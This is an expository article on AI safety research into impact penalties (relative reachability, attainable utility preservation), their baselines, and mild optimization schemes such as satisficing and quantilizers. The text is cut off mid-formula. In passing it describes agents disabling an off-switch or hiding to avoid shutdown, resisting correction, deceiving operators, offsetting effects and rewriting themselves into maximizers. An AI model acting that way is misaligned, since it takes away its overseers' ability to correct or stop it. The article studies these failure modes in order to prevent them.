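# Do impact penalties limit optimization or only change the objective?

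## Maximizing agents, side effects and the idea of an impact penalty

An impact penalty is a term that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward to discourage large or irreversible effects on the world. The agent still earns reward for its task, such as carrying a box across a room, but loses some for what it changes on the way. AI safety researchers began developing the idea around 2015. Its two best-known forms, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, both belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to behave from numerical rewards. The effect a penalty can have on such an agent depends on how the agent picks its actions.

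### How a maximizing agent chooses

Reinforcement learning usually describes the agent's situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, transition probabilities p(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a) that returns a number, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for the future. In a gridworld, a toy environment made of squares, a state might record the positions of the agent and every object, and the actions are single steps in four directions.

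A policy, written π, is a rule for acting: it assigns to each state the probabilities with which the agent takes each action. Following a policy yields a stream of rewards, and the agent's return is their discounted sum:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Discounting makes early reward worth more than late reward. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to an agent that needs 17.

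The value of a state under a policy, V^π(s), is the return the agent can expect if it starts in s and follows π. The Q-value, Q^π(s, a), is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and follows π afterwards. In a finite MDP at least one policy does as well as possible from every state. Write Q(s, a), without the π, for the Q-value under such a policy. It satisfies a recursive equation:

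Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

The sum is over the possible next states s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available to the agent there. An agent maximizes expected reward by taking, in every state, an action with the highest Q(s, a), written as argmax. Real systems are trained toward this standard but only approximate it, since nobody can compute exact Q-values for a large world.

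The rule depends only on the order of the Q-values, so the agent picks the top action whether it leads by a thousandth or by a thousand. What the designer wants affects the choice only through r. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates the danger with chess. An agent rewarded for taking pieces, as well as for winning, might find ways to take pieces even if that meant losing the game.

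### The vase and the omelette

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent that has to get from A to B as quickly as possible. The shortest path goes through a vase, which will break if the agent walks into it. Suppose this path takes 15 steps and the path around the vase takes 17. With Murphy's numbers, the first is worth 0.86 and the second 0.84. The reward function has no term for vases, so the agent walks through the vase because that path is worth 0.02 more.

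Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, define the side effects they study as those that would still occur if an oracle supplied an optimal policy for the reward function, so better learning does not remove them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) explains that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, and that an agent optimizing it may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage at its task. The research agenda *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) quotes a stronger version from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. When an objective depends on only some of the variables, he writes, the optimizing system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme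 values". On his account, the optimum often lies at those values, so the harm is not limited to occasional accidents.

The designer can solve the vase problem by adding a negative reward for breaking it. But the agent should also not scratch the furniture or bump into people, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a suite of test environments, calls the explicit listing of such constraints "both labor-intensive and brittle". Lindner and colleagues explain why the list seems endless. They divide the ideal reward into two parts, one for the task and one for how to behave in the environment whatever the task is. Designers think about the task, so they tend to get the first part roughly right, but the second has to cover everything else that could happen.

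One option is to penalize change itself. People have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to make things worse than better, and a penalty on change can roughly substitute for the missing part of the reward. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, describes the hope that "have fewer side effects" may have a simple core that a system could learn, whereas every item on a list of bad effects depends on human values. The entry also acknowledges that nobody yet knew how to state that core compactly.

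The bluntest way to discourage irreversible change is to forbid it. Some work on safe exploration, which tries to keep agents out of trouble while they learn, does something close to this by requiring that the agent always be able to return to its starting state. This rule protects the vase, but it fails in Krakovna and colleagues' other example, in which an agent's task is to make an omelette. Breaking eggs is irreversible, so the rule forbids making the omelette no matter how high the reward. The rule doesn't distinguish between breaking the vase, which the agent could have avoided by taking a little more time, and breaking the eggs, which it could not avoid.

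### Reward minus a penalty

A penalty replaces the ban with a price. At each step the agent receives

r(sₜ, aₜ) − λ · d(sₜ₊₁, bₜ₊₁)

Here r is the task reward as before. The baseline b is the state against which the designer measures impact, such as the starting state or the state the world would be in had the agent done nothing. The deviation measure d turns the difference between the actual state and the baseline into a number. The penalty weight λ, which is zero or more, is the amount of task reward subtracted per unit of measured impact. According to Lindner and colleagues, most proposals in the literature fit this form and differ in their choice of b and d.

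Suppose that breaking the vase and breaking the eggs each count as one unit of impact, penalized once and without discounting, and that everything else counts as zero. Suppose also that the omelette is worth 1 and doing nothing is worth 0. With λ = 0.3, walking through the vase yields 0.86 − 0.3 = 0.56, less than the 0.84 for going around, so the agent goes around. Making the omelette yields 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, more than doing nothing, so the agent breaks the eggs. Any λ between 0.02 and 1 gives this result. With a smaller λ the agent breaks the vase, and with a larger one it doesn't make the omelette.

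Since d treats the vase and the eggs alike, the agent in this example distinguishes the intended effect from the side effect by how much task reward depends on each. That amount can differ from how much people care about the effect. If the only way around the vase took 100 steps, the detour would be worth about 0.37, and the same agent with the same λ would go back to breaking the vase.

### Where the idea came from

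The first extended treatment is by two philosophers. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, a draft that they put online in 2017, start from goals that look harmless, such as making paperclips, filtering the spam in an email account or curing one person's cancer. A weak system will pursue them roughly as intended. For a very powerful one, shutting down the internet is also a way to stop spam, and killing the patient also destroys the cancer. The usual remedy is to write more safety conditions into the goal, and the list has to grow as the system's power grows. Armstrong and Levinstein propose to leave the goal simple and give the system the utility function

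U = u − λR

where u is the goal and R the penalty for impact. Their baseline is the world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on. To make that comparison well defined, they imagine that the start signal travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The AI then compares the future it expects given that the signal arrived with the future it expects given that it did not.

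Since every act moves atoms everywhere, a literal comparison would show enormous differences whatever the AI did. One of their answers is to describe worlds by millions or billions of coarse variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness at the South Pole, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. R is the largest difference that having the AI on rather than off makes to the probability of any combination of values. The AI must then pursue u while keeping these probabilities close to what they would be with the AI off.

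The proposal also restricts the goal itself. Armstrong and Levinstein want u to have an upper bound that the AI can approach without much difficulty, so that no gain in u could be large enough to outweigh a huge impact. They intend R to have no such bound. However, the version of R just described is a difference between two probabilities and cannot exceed 1, so λ would have to be larger than the whole range of u to provide this protection.

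Armstrong and Levinstein still worried about how to choose λ. A designer could start with a λ so high that the AI does nothing and lower it until the AI does something useful, but nobody knows how wide the useful range is. In the vase example it ran from 0.02 to 1 because the numbers were convenient. They think a designer could conceivably lower λ in a million small steps while the AI does nothing, then skip the whole safe range on the next step and get dangerous behavior. In some cases there may be no safe range, because just the news that an AI had done something could alter policy and research.

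They also saw that people often want a large impact. An AI with a low-impact goal would not aim the laser that deflects an asteroid. Their ingenious workaround uses two AIs, each of which computes one of the laser's two coordinates and is penalized only for the impact it would have if the other were switched off. The laser would miss with only one coordinate, so supplying that coordinate counts as having little impact. The workaround fails once either AI can detect that the other is running.

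Amodei and colleagues brought the idea into mainstream machine learning a year later. They listed negative side effects among five practical problems in AI safety and used the term "impact regularizer" for a penalty on change to the environment. The penalty would make the agent prefer less disruptive ways to reach its goal, or perhaps give it a limited "budget" of impact. They warned that an agent penalized for any distance from the starting state will resist all change, including natural change and the actions of other agents. They thought it better to compare with a policy of doing nothing, though doing nothing is not always passive, as when a robot suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box.

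### Three problems in one agenda

Taylor and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote their 2016 agenda with far more capable systems in mind. It lists eight open problems, three of which appear one after another under separate headings.

Impact measures would give a system a reason to pursue its goal with few side effects. If it builds a house for a homeless family, for example, it should not tear down the neighbors' houses for materials. But the measure should still allow the family's life to improve, which is also a large effect. The agenda's main criticism of Armstrong and Levinstein's approach is that it cannot distinguish this intended effect from unwanted ones.

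Mild optimization concerns how hard a system pursues its goal. A mild optimizer would achieve its goal fairly well, with fairly high probability, and then stop, whereas a maximizer keeps spending resources to improve its expected score. The agenda considers a few ways to achieve this, such as accepting any plan that scores above a threshold, and finds none sufficient.

Averting instrumental incentives means preventing the incentives that almost any goal gives a system. A system will not achieve its current goal if someone switches it off or gives it a different one, and more resources help with nearly everything. So by default, a capable system has reason to resist shutdown, deceive its operators and compete for resources.

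The agenda's case for treating mild optimization separately rests on three imagined systems. The first has the task of making paperclips and makes as many as physically possible. The second has the task of making only 1,000, and it uses every resource and trick it has to become surer that it made 1,000. The third has an impact measure that penalizes side effects, and it "uses every resource at its disposal" to keep bystanders from noticing it during its daily tasks. This third example is a single sentence of speculation with no model behind it. It also assumes that the measure counts bystanders' reactions but not the effort used to avoid them, and a better measure might penalize both. Still, Taylor and colleagues list this system with the two paperclip makers as another case of trying too hard.

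They thought the problems were related, because a system with no incentive to acquire more computing power would stay about as capable as its designers made it, and mildness would then be much easier to arrange. But their conclusion describes the system they would like as "conservative, low-impact, mildly-optimizing", with low impact and mildness as distinct properties, and it lists instrumental incentives separately.

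The early papers also differ on what a penalty is meant to protect against. Amodei and colleagues count side effects among the problems caused by a wrong objective function, so for them the penalty helps repair the objective. Armstrong and Levinstein are willing to leave the objective crude, but want their variables to be so numerous and diverse that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of them.

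Two questions are therefore open. Does an agent with an impact penalty optimize less, or does it maximize a different function just as hard? And does the penalty address the problem that many goals tend to make power useful, or the problem that an objective fails to express what its designers want?

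## Relative reachability and attainable utility preservation as reward functions

Armstrong and Levinstein proposed comparing worlds using millions or billions of coarse variables. Relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) don't need such a list because they measure what the agent could still do. Breaking a vase matters, for example, because the agent can no longer put flowers in it. Both measures use the value functions of ordinary reinforcement learning, so both are built from estimates of how well a maximizing agent could achieve some goal.

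### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues begin with how easily an agent in state x could get to state y. They suppose that it earns 1 for arriving at y and nothing for anything else, and define the reachability of y as the value of x under the best policy for that reward:

Reach(x, y) = max over π of E[γᵣᴺ]

N is the number of steps policy π takes from x to y, E is the expected value, and γᵣ is a discount factor that may differ from the task's. With γᵣ = 0.99, a state three steps away has a reachability of 0.97, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. With γᵣ = 1, distance doesn't matter and reachability is the probability of ever arriving, which is either 1 or 0 in a deterministic world.

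A designer could stop there and penalize 1 − Reach(s, b), the difficulty of getting from the current state s back to the baseline b. But this "unreachability" measure hits its maximum of 1 as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after one broken vase the next ninety-nine are free. RR looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d_RR(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max(Reach(b, y) − Reach(s, y), 0)

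The sum runs over all states y, and |S| is the number of states. If a world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline, and an action makes two of them unreachable, then without discounting those two contribute 1 each and the others 0, so the deviation is 2/10 = 0.2. With discounting, the measure also depends on how long states take to reach. If all ten states were three steps away and the action also moved the eight still-reachable states one step further away, then with γᵣ = 0.99 the two unreachable states would contribute 0.970 each and the other eight about 0.01 each, giving a deviation of 0.202.

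The max keeps gains from cancelling losses. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent that loses access to one state and gains access to another can have the same empowerment as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment could be zero even if the agent smashed a vase.

RR grows with the size of the damage, though not in proportion to it. If the only things that can change in a room are three vases, which the agent can break but not repair, the room has eight possible states, one for each combination of broken and intact vases. All eight are reachable at the start. Breaking one vase leaves four reachable, a deviation of 0.5. Breaking the second raises the deviation to 0.75 and the third to 0.875, so each vase adds half as much deviation as the one before. RR also simplifies by weighting all states equally, although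 people care about some possibilities much more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest adding weights to the sum, perhaps learned from human feedback.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the destinations with arbitrary goals. The designer supplies a finite set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, R₂, … Rₙ. Nobody asks the agent to pursue these goals, but for each one it learns a Q-value Qᵢ(s, a), the return it could expect if it took action a now and then devoted itself to Rᵢ. The penalty compares this with doing nothing for one step, an action written ∅:

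Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Both sums run over the auxiliary goals, and this version of the scale requires their rewards to be positive. Suppose three goals have values of 10, 6 and 4 for an agent that does nothing now, and pushing a crate would change these values to 7, 6 and 5. The penalty is 3 + 0 + 1 = 4, because it counts the increase for the third goal as well as the decrease for the first. The scale is 20, so the ratio is 0.2. At λ = 0.67, the default in the paper's experiments, 0.134 is subtracted from the task reward for the push.

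The penalty is divided by the scale because the size of an auxiliary reward is arbitrary. Multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten multiplies both sums by ten and leaves their ratio unchanged. But adding a constant to every auxiliary reward can change the ratio. In a task without an end, it leaves the unscaled penalty the same but increases the scale, so every action is penalized less. Turner and colleagues offer an alternative that avoids this problem by dividing by the penalty for some mild reference action. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the 2018 blog post in which Turner first described AUP, used the impact of a device that makes a single paperclip as the reference.

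The auxiliary goals need not include the one the designer has in mind. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues drew 30 reward functions at random, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1. They expect the abilities to pursue different goals to be correlated, so that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will usually stay able to pursue the intended one.

One case from the paper shows what λ does. In several of the gridworlds, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal square and the episode then ends. Once it has ended, the agent can earn nothing on any auxiliary goal, so every Qᵢ(s, a) for the final step is 0. The penalty is therefore the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), which is exactly the scale. The ratio is 1 whatever the random goals happen to be, and the net reward for reaching the goal is

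R_AUP = 1 − λ

At λ = 0.67, the net reward for finishing is 0.33, before any penalties on the way. Doing nothing yields 0, so finishing is still worthwhile. Once λ exceeds 1, the net reward is negative and the agent never finishes. But the penalty for ending the episode has little to do with damage, since the agent would incur it even for stepping onto the goal square in an empty room.

The threshold at 1 depends on the scale. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to a much larger game and dropped the scale, averaging the absolute differences over the auxiliary goals. The penalty for finishing an episode is then λ times the average value of those goals, which depends on how large their rewards are. In their main comparison, λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1 during training, and these values cannot be compared with the earlier paper's 0.67.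 In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) list the lack of a principled way to choose λ as one of AUP's three main limitations.

All these formulas measure the agent's own abilities. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this with its own method, which protects those affected by the agent's actions. Turner acknowledged from the start that the agent's attainable utilities were a proxy, having considered measuring what humanity can attain in the blog post and found that too complicated. The proxy can fail when an action hurts people without making anything harder for the agent.

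### The three baselines

Both measures compare the present with a baseline. The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate a problem with this choice using a restaurant conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi to a customer, who eats it. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so it counts as a deviation even though the agent didn't cause it. The agent can reduce its penalty by taking the dish off the belt, which they call *interference*.

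The inaction baseline removes that incentive. It is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing since the start, and in that world the customer also eats the sushi. But suppose a vase on the belt is about to fall, and the agent earns a reward for lifting it off. The vase breaks in the inaction world, so the agent is penalized at every step that the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 0.1 per step and 15 steps remain, keeping the vase intact adds up to a penalty of 1.5. The agent can avoid most of that by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt to break. This is called *offsetting*, and it depends on the deviation measure as well as the baseline. Undiscounted RR gives the agent no reason to offset, because an agent that has lifted a vase off the belt can always put it back, so no state has become unreachable.

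Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline used in the AUP formula. At each step, it compares the agent's action with doing nothing at that step, given everything the agent has already done. The penalty counts an effect once, when the agent causes it, and is always zero for doing nothing. After the rescue, the intact vase is part of the baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it.

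It can miss delayed effects. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it hits the ground the fall is part of the baseline. In the off-switch example from *Conservative Agency*, a switch will shut the agent down unless the agent disables it within two steps, and the only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If the agent does nothing on the first step, it can still disable the switch on the second, so its attainable value hardly falls. Turner and colleagues therefore calculate a penalty of only 1 for disabling the switch immediately. If disabling the switch were compared with being shut down, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

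The remedy is an *inaction rollout*. The agent uses a model of the world to predict what would happen if it did nothing for a while, starting once from the state after the action and once from the baseline state, and compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at a single later step, while Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over all later steps so that effects after any cut-off also count.

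Krakovna's group later changed its mind about which baseline to prefer. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. When the agent opens the door, a rollout predicts the broken vase, and the agent is penalized then, whether or not it later closes the door. Once the door is open, the broken vase is the default outcome, so closing the door does not reduce its penalty. The inaction baseline, which starts from the beginning of the episode, does give the agent a reason to close the door.

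Closing the door is a kind of offsetting that people want. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline and relies on the task reward to prevent unwanted offsetting. If the agent earns reward for every state in which the vase is intact, and not just for lifting it, it has no reason to put the vase back. This seems reasonable for a vase, but it shifts some of the work back to the designer, who must know which effects belong to the task.

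A baseline represents what would happen by default, which can be terrible, so it isn't a standard of good behavior either. If an agent driving along a winding road did nothing, the car would crash. Krakovna and colleagues point out that such an agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) makes the same distinction between a reference point for measuring impact and a value against which to judge performance.

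### Losses and gains

Relative reachability penalizes only the loss of states the agent could otherwise reach, while attainable utility preservation penalizes any change in the agent's abilities, including gains. Penalizing gains seems odd at first, because people don't mind if an agent gets better at what they want from it.

Turner and colleagues justify using the absolute difference with the example of shutdown. Suppose the agent predicts that people will switch it off if it does nothing. It could achieve none of its auxiliary goals once switched off, so all the values in the baseline are low. If it hides in the factory instead, all those values go up. A measure that counts only losses would not penalize hiding, but the absolute difference does. The designers need the absolute difference because they have to be able to correct the agent, and the agent has to be able to do the right task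 after a correction.

*Towards a New Impact Measure* gives a more general reason. Compared with doing nothing, an action can reduce what the agent is able to achieve by using up resources that other goals need, or increase it, as when the agent develops a powerful, widely applicable algorithm. Turner counts both as impact. For example, turning the planet into paperclips reduces the agent's ability to achieve other goals, while acquiring the means to do so increases its ability to achieve almost anything.

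The post also proves a small theorem, "no free attainable utility", which states that if an action changes how well the agent could do at one goal, it also changes how well the agent could do at some other goal. The proof assumes that the auxiliary set contains every computable utility function over the agent's future actions and observations, so the set always includes another function that rates the newly available futures highly. A designer who uses 30 reward functions, or only one, has no such guarantee, because the set may not include a function whose attainable value changes.

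Krakovna and colleagues note that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than penalizing losses alone does. If someone asks an agent to repair a bridge, the repair makes many other goals easier, and the agent incurs a penalty for every one of them in its auxiliary set. Some later work has gone back to one-sided penalties. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), for instance, adopts the stepwise baseline but penalizes only negative effects.

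### One family of measures

Krakovna and colleagues put both measures into a single formula, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s, b) = Σ wₓ · f(Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s))

Here x ranges over a set of things worth being able to do, Vₓ is how well the agent could do x from a given state, wₓ is a weight, and f turns a difference in Vₓ into a penalty. For RR, x ranges over states, Vₓ is the reachability of x, every weight is 1/|S|, and f(d) = max(d, 0). For the attainable utility measure behind AUP, x ranges over the auxiliary reward functions, Vₓ is the best return the agent could get on x, every weight is 1 divided by the number of functions, and f(d) = |d|. Dividing by Scale(s), as the 2019 version of AUP does, is equivalent to choosing different weights.

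A designer can choose f separately from the rest of the penalty, and can build an RR that counts gains or an AUP that ignores them. RR becomes a special case of the general measure if there is one auxiliary reward function per state, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, and the agent cannot visit the state twice in an episode. Otherwise the agent could collect the 1 repeatedly, whereas reachability counts each state only once. So much of the difference between the published methods comes from the baseline and f. Turner and colleagues expect that RR would pass all five of their tests if it had AUP's stepwise baseline and absolute difference.

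In practice, relative reachability (RR) and attainable utility preservation (AUP) also differ in how much computation they need. Exact RR needs the reachability of every state from every other, which means 100 million pairs in a world of 10,000 states, while AUP needs one Q-function per auxiliary goal.

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues also shows that RR can be rewritten as a bonus. Imagine that after its current task the agent will receive a second one, which is to reach some state chosen at random. The designer pays it in advance for being well placed to do so, but only for what would also have been achievable had it done nothing. Let n be the number of steps the agent would need for the second task from where it is now, and n′ the number it would need from the baseline. In a deterministic world the bonus for that task is the smaller of γⁿ and γⁿ′, and the RR penalty is

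max(γⁿ′ − γⁿ, 0) = γⁿ′ − min(γⁿ, γⁿ′)

With γ = 0.99, n′ = 3 and n = 5, the penalty is 0.970 − 0.951 = 0.019 and the bonus is 0.951. If the agent reduces n, the penalty falls by exactly as much as the bonus rises, because γⁿ′ depends only on the baseline, which the agent cannot change when the baseline is what would have happened had it never acted. So if the penalty and bonus apply at the same moments, subtracting the penalty gives the same incentives as adding the bonus. An agent with an RR penalty therefore behaves as if it were rewarded both for doing the task and for preserving its options.

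### What the agent computes

None of these formulas specifies how the agent chooses actions. Krakovna and colleagues write that the penalty "acts as an intrinsic pseudo-reward", meaning a reward that the designer calculates and adds to the task reward. Their agent then runs ordinary Q-learning on the total, improving its estimates of Q-values from experience. Turner's doctoral thesis *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which collects the work on AUP, also uses the term "pseudo-reward function".

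Turner and colleagues write more explicitly in *Conservative Agency* that the AUP reward "defines a new MDP", in which R_AUP replaces the task reward and everything else stays the same. The agent can then compute R_AUP "and the corresponding optimal policy". This is exactly right for the stepwise baseline, where the penalty depends only on the current state and action. Under the inaction baseline, the penalty also depends on elapsed time, so the designer would first have to add the clock or the baseline state to the state description.

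Their learning algorithm makes the point in four lines. It loops over the auxiliary reward functions, with AUP as one more entry on the list, and applies the same update to each:

Q′ = Rᵢ(s, a) + γ · max Qᵢ(s′, a′)

Qᵢ(s, a) ← Qᵢ(s, a) + α · (Q′ − Qᵢ(s, a))

Here α is the learning rate, which sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The update for AUP has the same max as the update for any other reward.

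The agent learns the auxiliary Q-values while already using them to calculate its penalty, so R_AUP keeps changing at first. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent's Q-values still converge to the optimal ones for the reward that R_AUP settles on. Ordinary Q-learning converges for each auxiliary goal, so the penalty and the scale converge, and so does R_AUP, which leaves the agent learning from an almost fixed reward. The proof assumes a finite number of states and actions, endless exploration that gradually gives way to greedy choice, and a suitably shrinking learning rate. It does not establish how long convergence takes. An error in the reward can grow by a factor of up to 1/(1 − γ) in the Q-values, so at γ = 0.996 an error of 0.001 in R_AUP can shift a Q-value by up to 0.25.

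The experiments used maximizers too. In the 2019 paper, two agents learned by Q-learning, and the rest were planners that searched nine steps ahead for the optimal course of action. In the 2020 future-task experiments, every agent that used the exact auxiliary reward ended up with the optimal policy for its reward, which the researchers had computed separately as a check. That paper also defines interference in terms of optimal policies. An auxiliary reward creates an interference incentive if doing nothing is not the best policy when the task reward is set to zero. The paper's main theorem is that the bonus with a baseline creates no such incentive in deterministic worlds. A designer can use this guarantee to predict what a maximizing agent will do, but it would be less useful for an agent that did not strictly maximize.

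The same reading holds for the 2026 restatement by Overman and Bayati, who call R_AUP "a regularized objective". In their own variant, the agent takes the action that maximizes utility minus λ times the penalty, and breaks ties in favor of a designated cautious action.

The word "regularized" comes from statistics, where a term that penalizes complicated models keeps a learner from fitting its data too closely. Turner relies heavily on this comparison. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes an ordinary reward maximizer as overfitting the world to an incomplete goal, and Turner wants to be able to tell it to "optimize the environment some". A regularized learner still minimizes its total loss as well as it can, and the agent in the post still searches for the best possible plan and takes the first step of it, although the quoted phrase sounds like a request for less optimization. Turner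 rejects the idea that the penalty comes on top of what the agent "really wants", because the agent evaluates outcomes with the modified utility function.

The post describes one way a penalty might change the agent's choice rule. Thinking uses energy, so an agent that accounted for this might find that searching for the last tiny reduction in impact was itself impactful. It might then replace its rule with a milder one. Turner labels this "heavy speculation" and lists the incentive to self-modify among the proposal's possible flaws. Turner initially had the intuition that low impact and mild optimization were really the same problem, but no longer believed this by the time the post appeared.

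## What limiting optimization means

An impact penalty changes how an agent's options are scored, while mild optimization changes how the agent uses those scores to choose. The Arbital entry *Mild optimization* gives the example of an agent asked to paint one car pink. A mild optimizer paints one car pink and then stops, rather than filling galaxies with pink cars or trying to improve the twentieth decimal place of its score.

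Like the 2016 agenda, Arbital treats mildness and low impact as separate properties, and it says mildness would make an impact measure less likely to fail. A maximizer searches for the plan with the smallest measured impact and may well find a flaw in the measure, whereas a mild optimizer would accept any plan with fairly low impact. Arbital recommends building both properties into the same agent and giving it a small goal that it can clearly achieve.

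Taylor and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that it was unclear how to measure optimization, and therefore how to penalize a system for optimizing too hard. Most proposals therefore specify particular rules for choosing actions.

### Satisficing

The oldest of these rules comes from Herbert Simon, who called it satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) restates the idea as organizing behavior around an aspiration level, a result the agent would accept, rather than around an optimum. A designer can make an agent satisfice by changing either its utility function or its choice rule.

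Suppose an agent's utility function is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise. Additional pink cars add no utility, but the agent still behaves like the agent in the agenda's example that makes 1,000 paperclips. Its expected utility is the probability that at least one car is pink, so it prefers a plan with a 0.9999 probability of success to one with 0.999. Arbital describes the limiting case, in which spending one more unit of energy always makes success slightly more likely, so the agent uses all the energy it can reach. Bounding a utility function, which means giving it an upper limit, is therefore another way of modifying the objective.

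The other way is to let the agent accept any plan whose expected utility reaches a threshold, say 0.95. This permits mild plans, such as buying a can of paint and spraying the car, but it also permits turning all reachable matter into pink cars, which would succeed with a probability of perhaps 0.99999999. What the agent does depends on which acceptable plan it finds first. Taylor and colleagues imagine a clever system that has to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% probability. The first strategy it considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the requirement. They add that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested satisficing agents in 2014, acknowledged this flaw.

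A further problem, which Armstrong raised in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), is that a satisficer may turn itself into a maximizer. A maximizer can expect at least as much utility as a satisficer in the same position, because the satisficer sometimes takes an option that is merely good enough. If some complicated strategy would bring a satisficer up to its threshold, it could also get there by becoming a maximizer, which would then carry out the strategy. For an agent that can rewrite its own code, this may be much easier than carrying out the strategy as a satisficer.

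Commenters objected that an agent already above its threshold has no reason to change, but one of them gave an example in which only the rewrite works. Sally, a satisficer whose target is 9 paperclips, is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. A satisficer would accept the 9, so Sally can expect ½ · 8 + ½ · 9 = 8.5, which is below her target. A maximizer would turn down the 9 and take the 10, so it can expect ½ · 8 + ½ · 10 = 9. Sally therefore reaches her target only by becoming a maximizer before the toss. Another commenter replied that an agent that chooses whole strategies in advance needs no rewrite, but such an agent would act like a maximizer here from the start.

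The word "want" in Armstrong's title is too strong for most cases, in which a satisficer is indifferent between staying as it is and becoming a maximizer. Arbital's version of the argument relies only on this indifference. A satisficer approves of other ways of choosing as well as its own, so nothing keeps it mild. The change could be as small as a program step that takes the top item from a ranked list, which is as easy to write as one that takes a random good item.

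Some later work replaces the threshold with an exact target. *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* studies agents that try to make the expected value of some variable equal a given number. Such an agent would reject a plan that overshoots the number on average, but the target alone would not rule out a drastic plan that hits it.

### Stopping early and searching less

A designer can also limit how much work goes into finding a good plan. In machine learning, people often stop training before the model fits its data as closely as it could, because it then works better on new data. Game developers restrict how many moves ahead the computer player looks so that humans can sometimes win. Taylor and colleagues treat early stopping as an ad hoc form of mild optimization and add that many systems are mild only because they lack the resources to optimize harder.

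The case for stopping early rests on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, 2023) found that in a wide range of environments, optimizing an imperfect reward improved true performance up to a point and often reduced it afterwards. It also derived a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximizing its reward function, unless that function contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. But however little of this information is available, some reward function does better than the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. This result, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law", shows only that such a reward function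 and limit exist, so a designer would still have to find them.

A limit on how many plans an agent considers protects less as the agent gets better at thinking of high-scoring plans. Suppose an agent thinks of 1,000 plans and takes the best, and each plan has a one-in-a-million chance of being some extreme plan that would score highest. The agent's probability of finding the extreme plan is then about 0.001. If the agent improves so that the chance per plan rises to one in a thousand, the probability becomes 0.63, although the agent still considers only 1,000 plans.

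### Quantilizers

A quantilizer avoids this by drawing its actions from a distribution that stays fixed however clever the agent becomes. Jessica Taylor proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. MIRI is short for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Fix a reference distribution D over actions, for example how likely a person would be to take each one.
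2. Rank the actions by expected utility.
3. Go down the ranking from the top until the actions passed have a total probability of q under D.
4. Choose one of these actions at random, in proportion to its probability under D.

With q = 0.01, the agent picks a random action from the top 1%. With q = 1 it just imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches 0 it approaches a maximizer over the actions that D allows. The probability of choosing action a is

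Q(a) = D(a)/q

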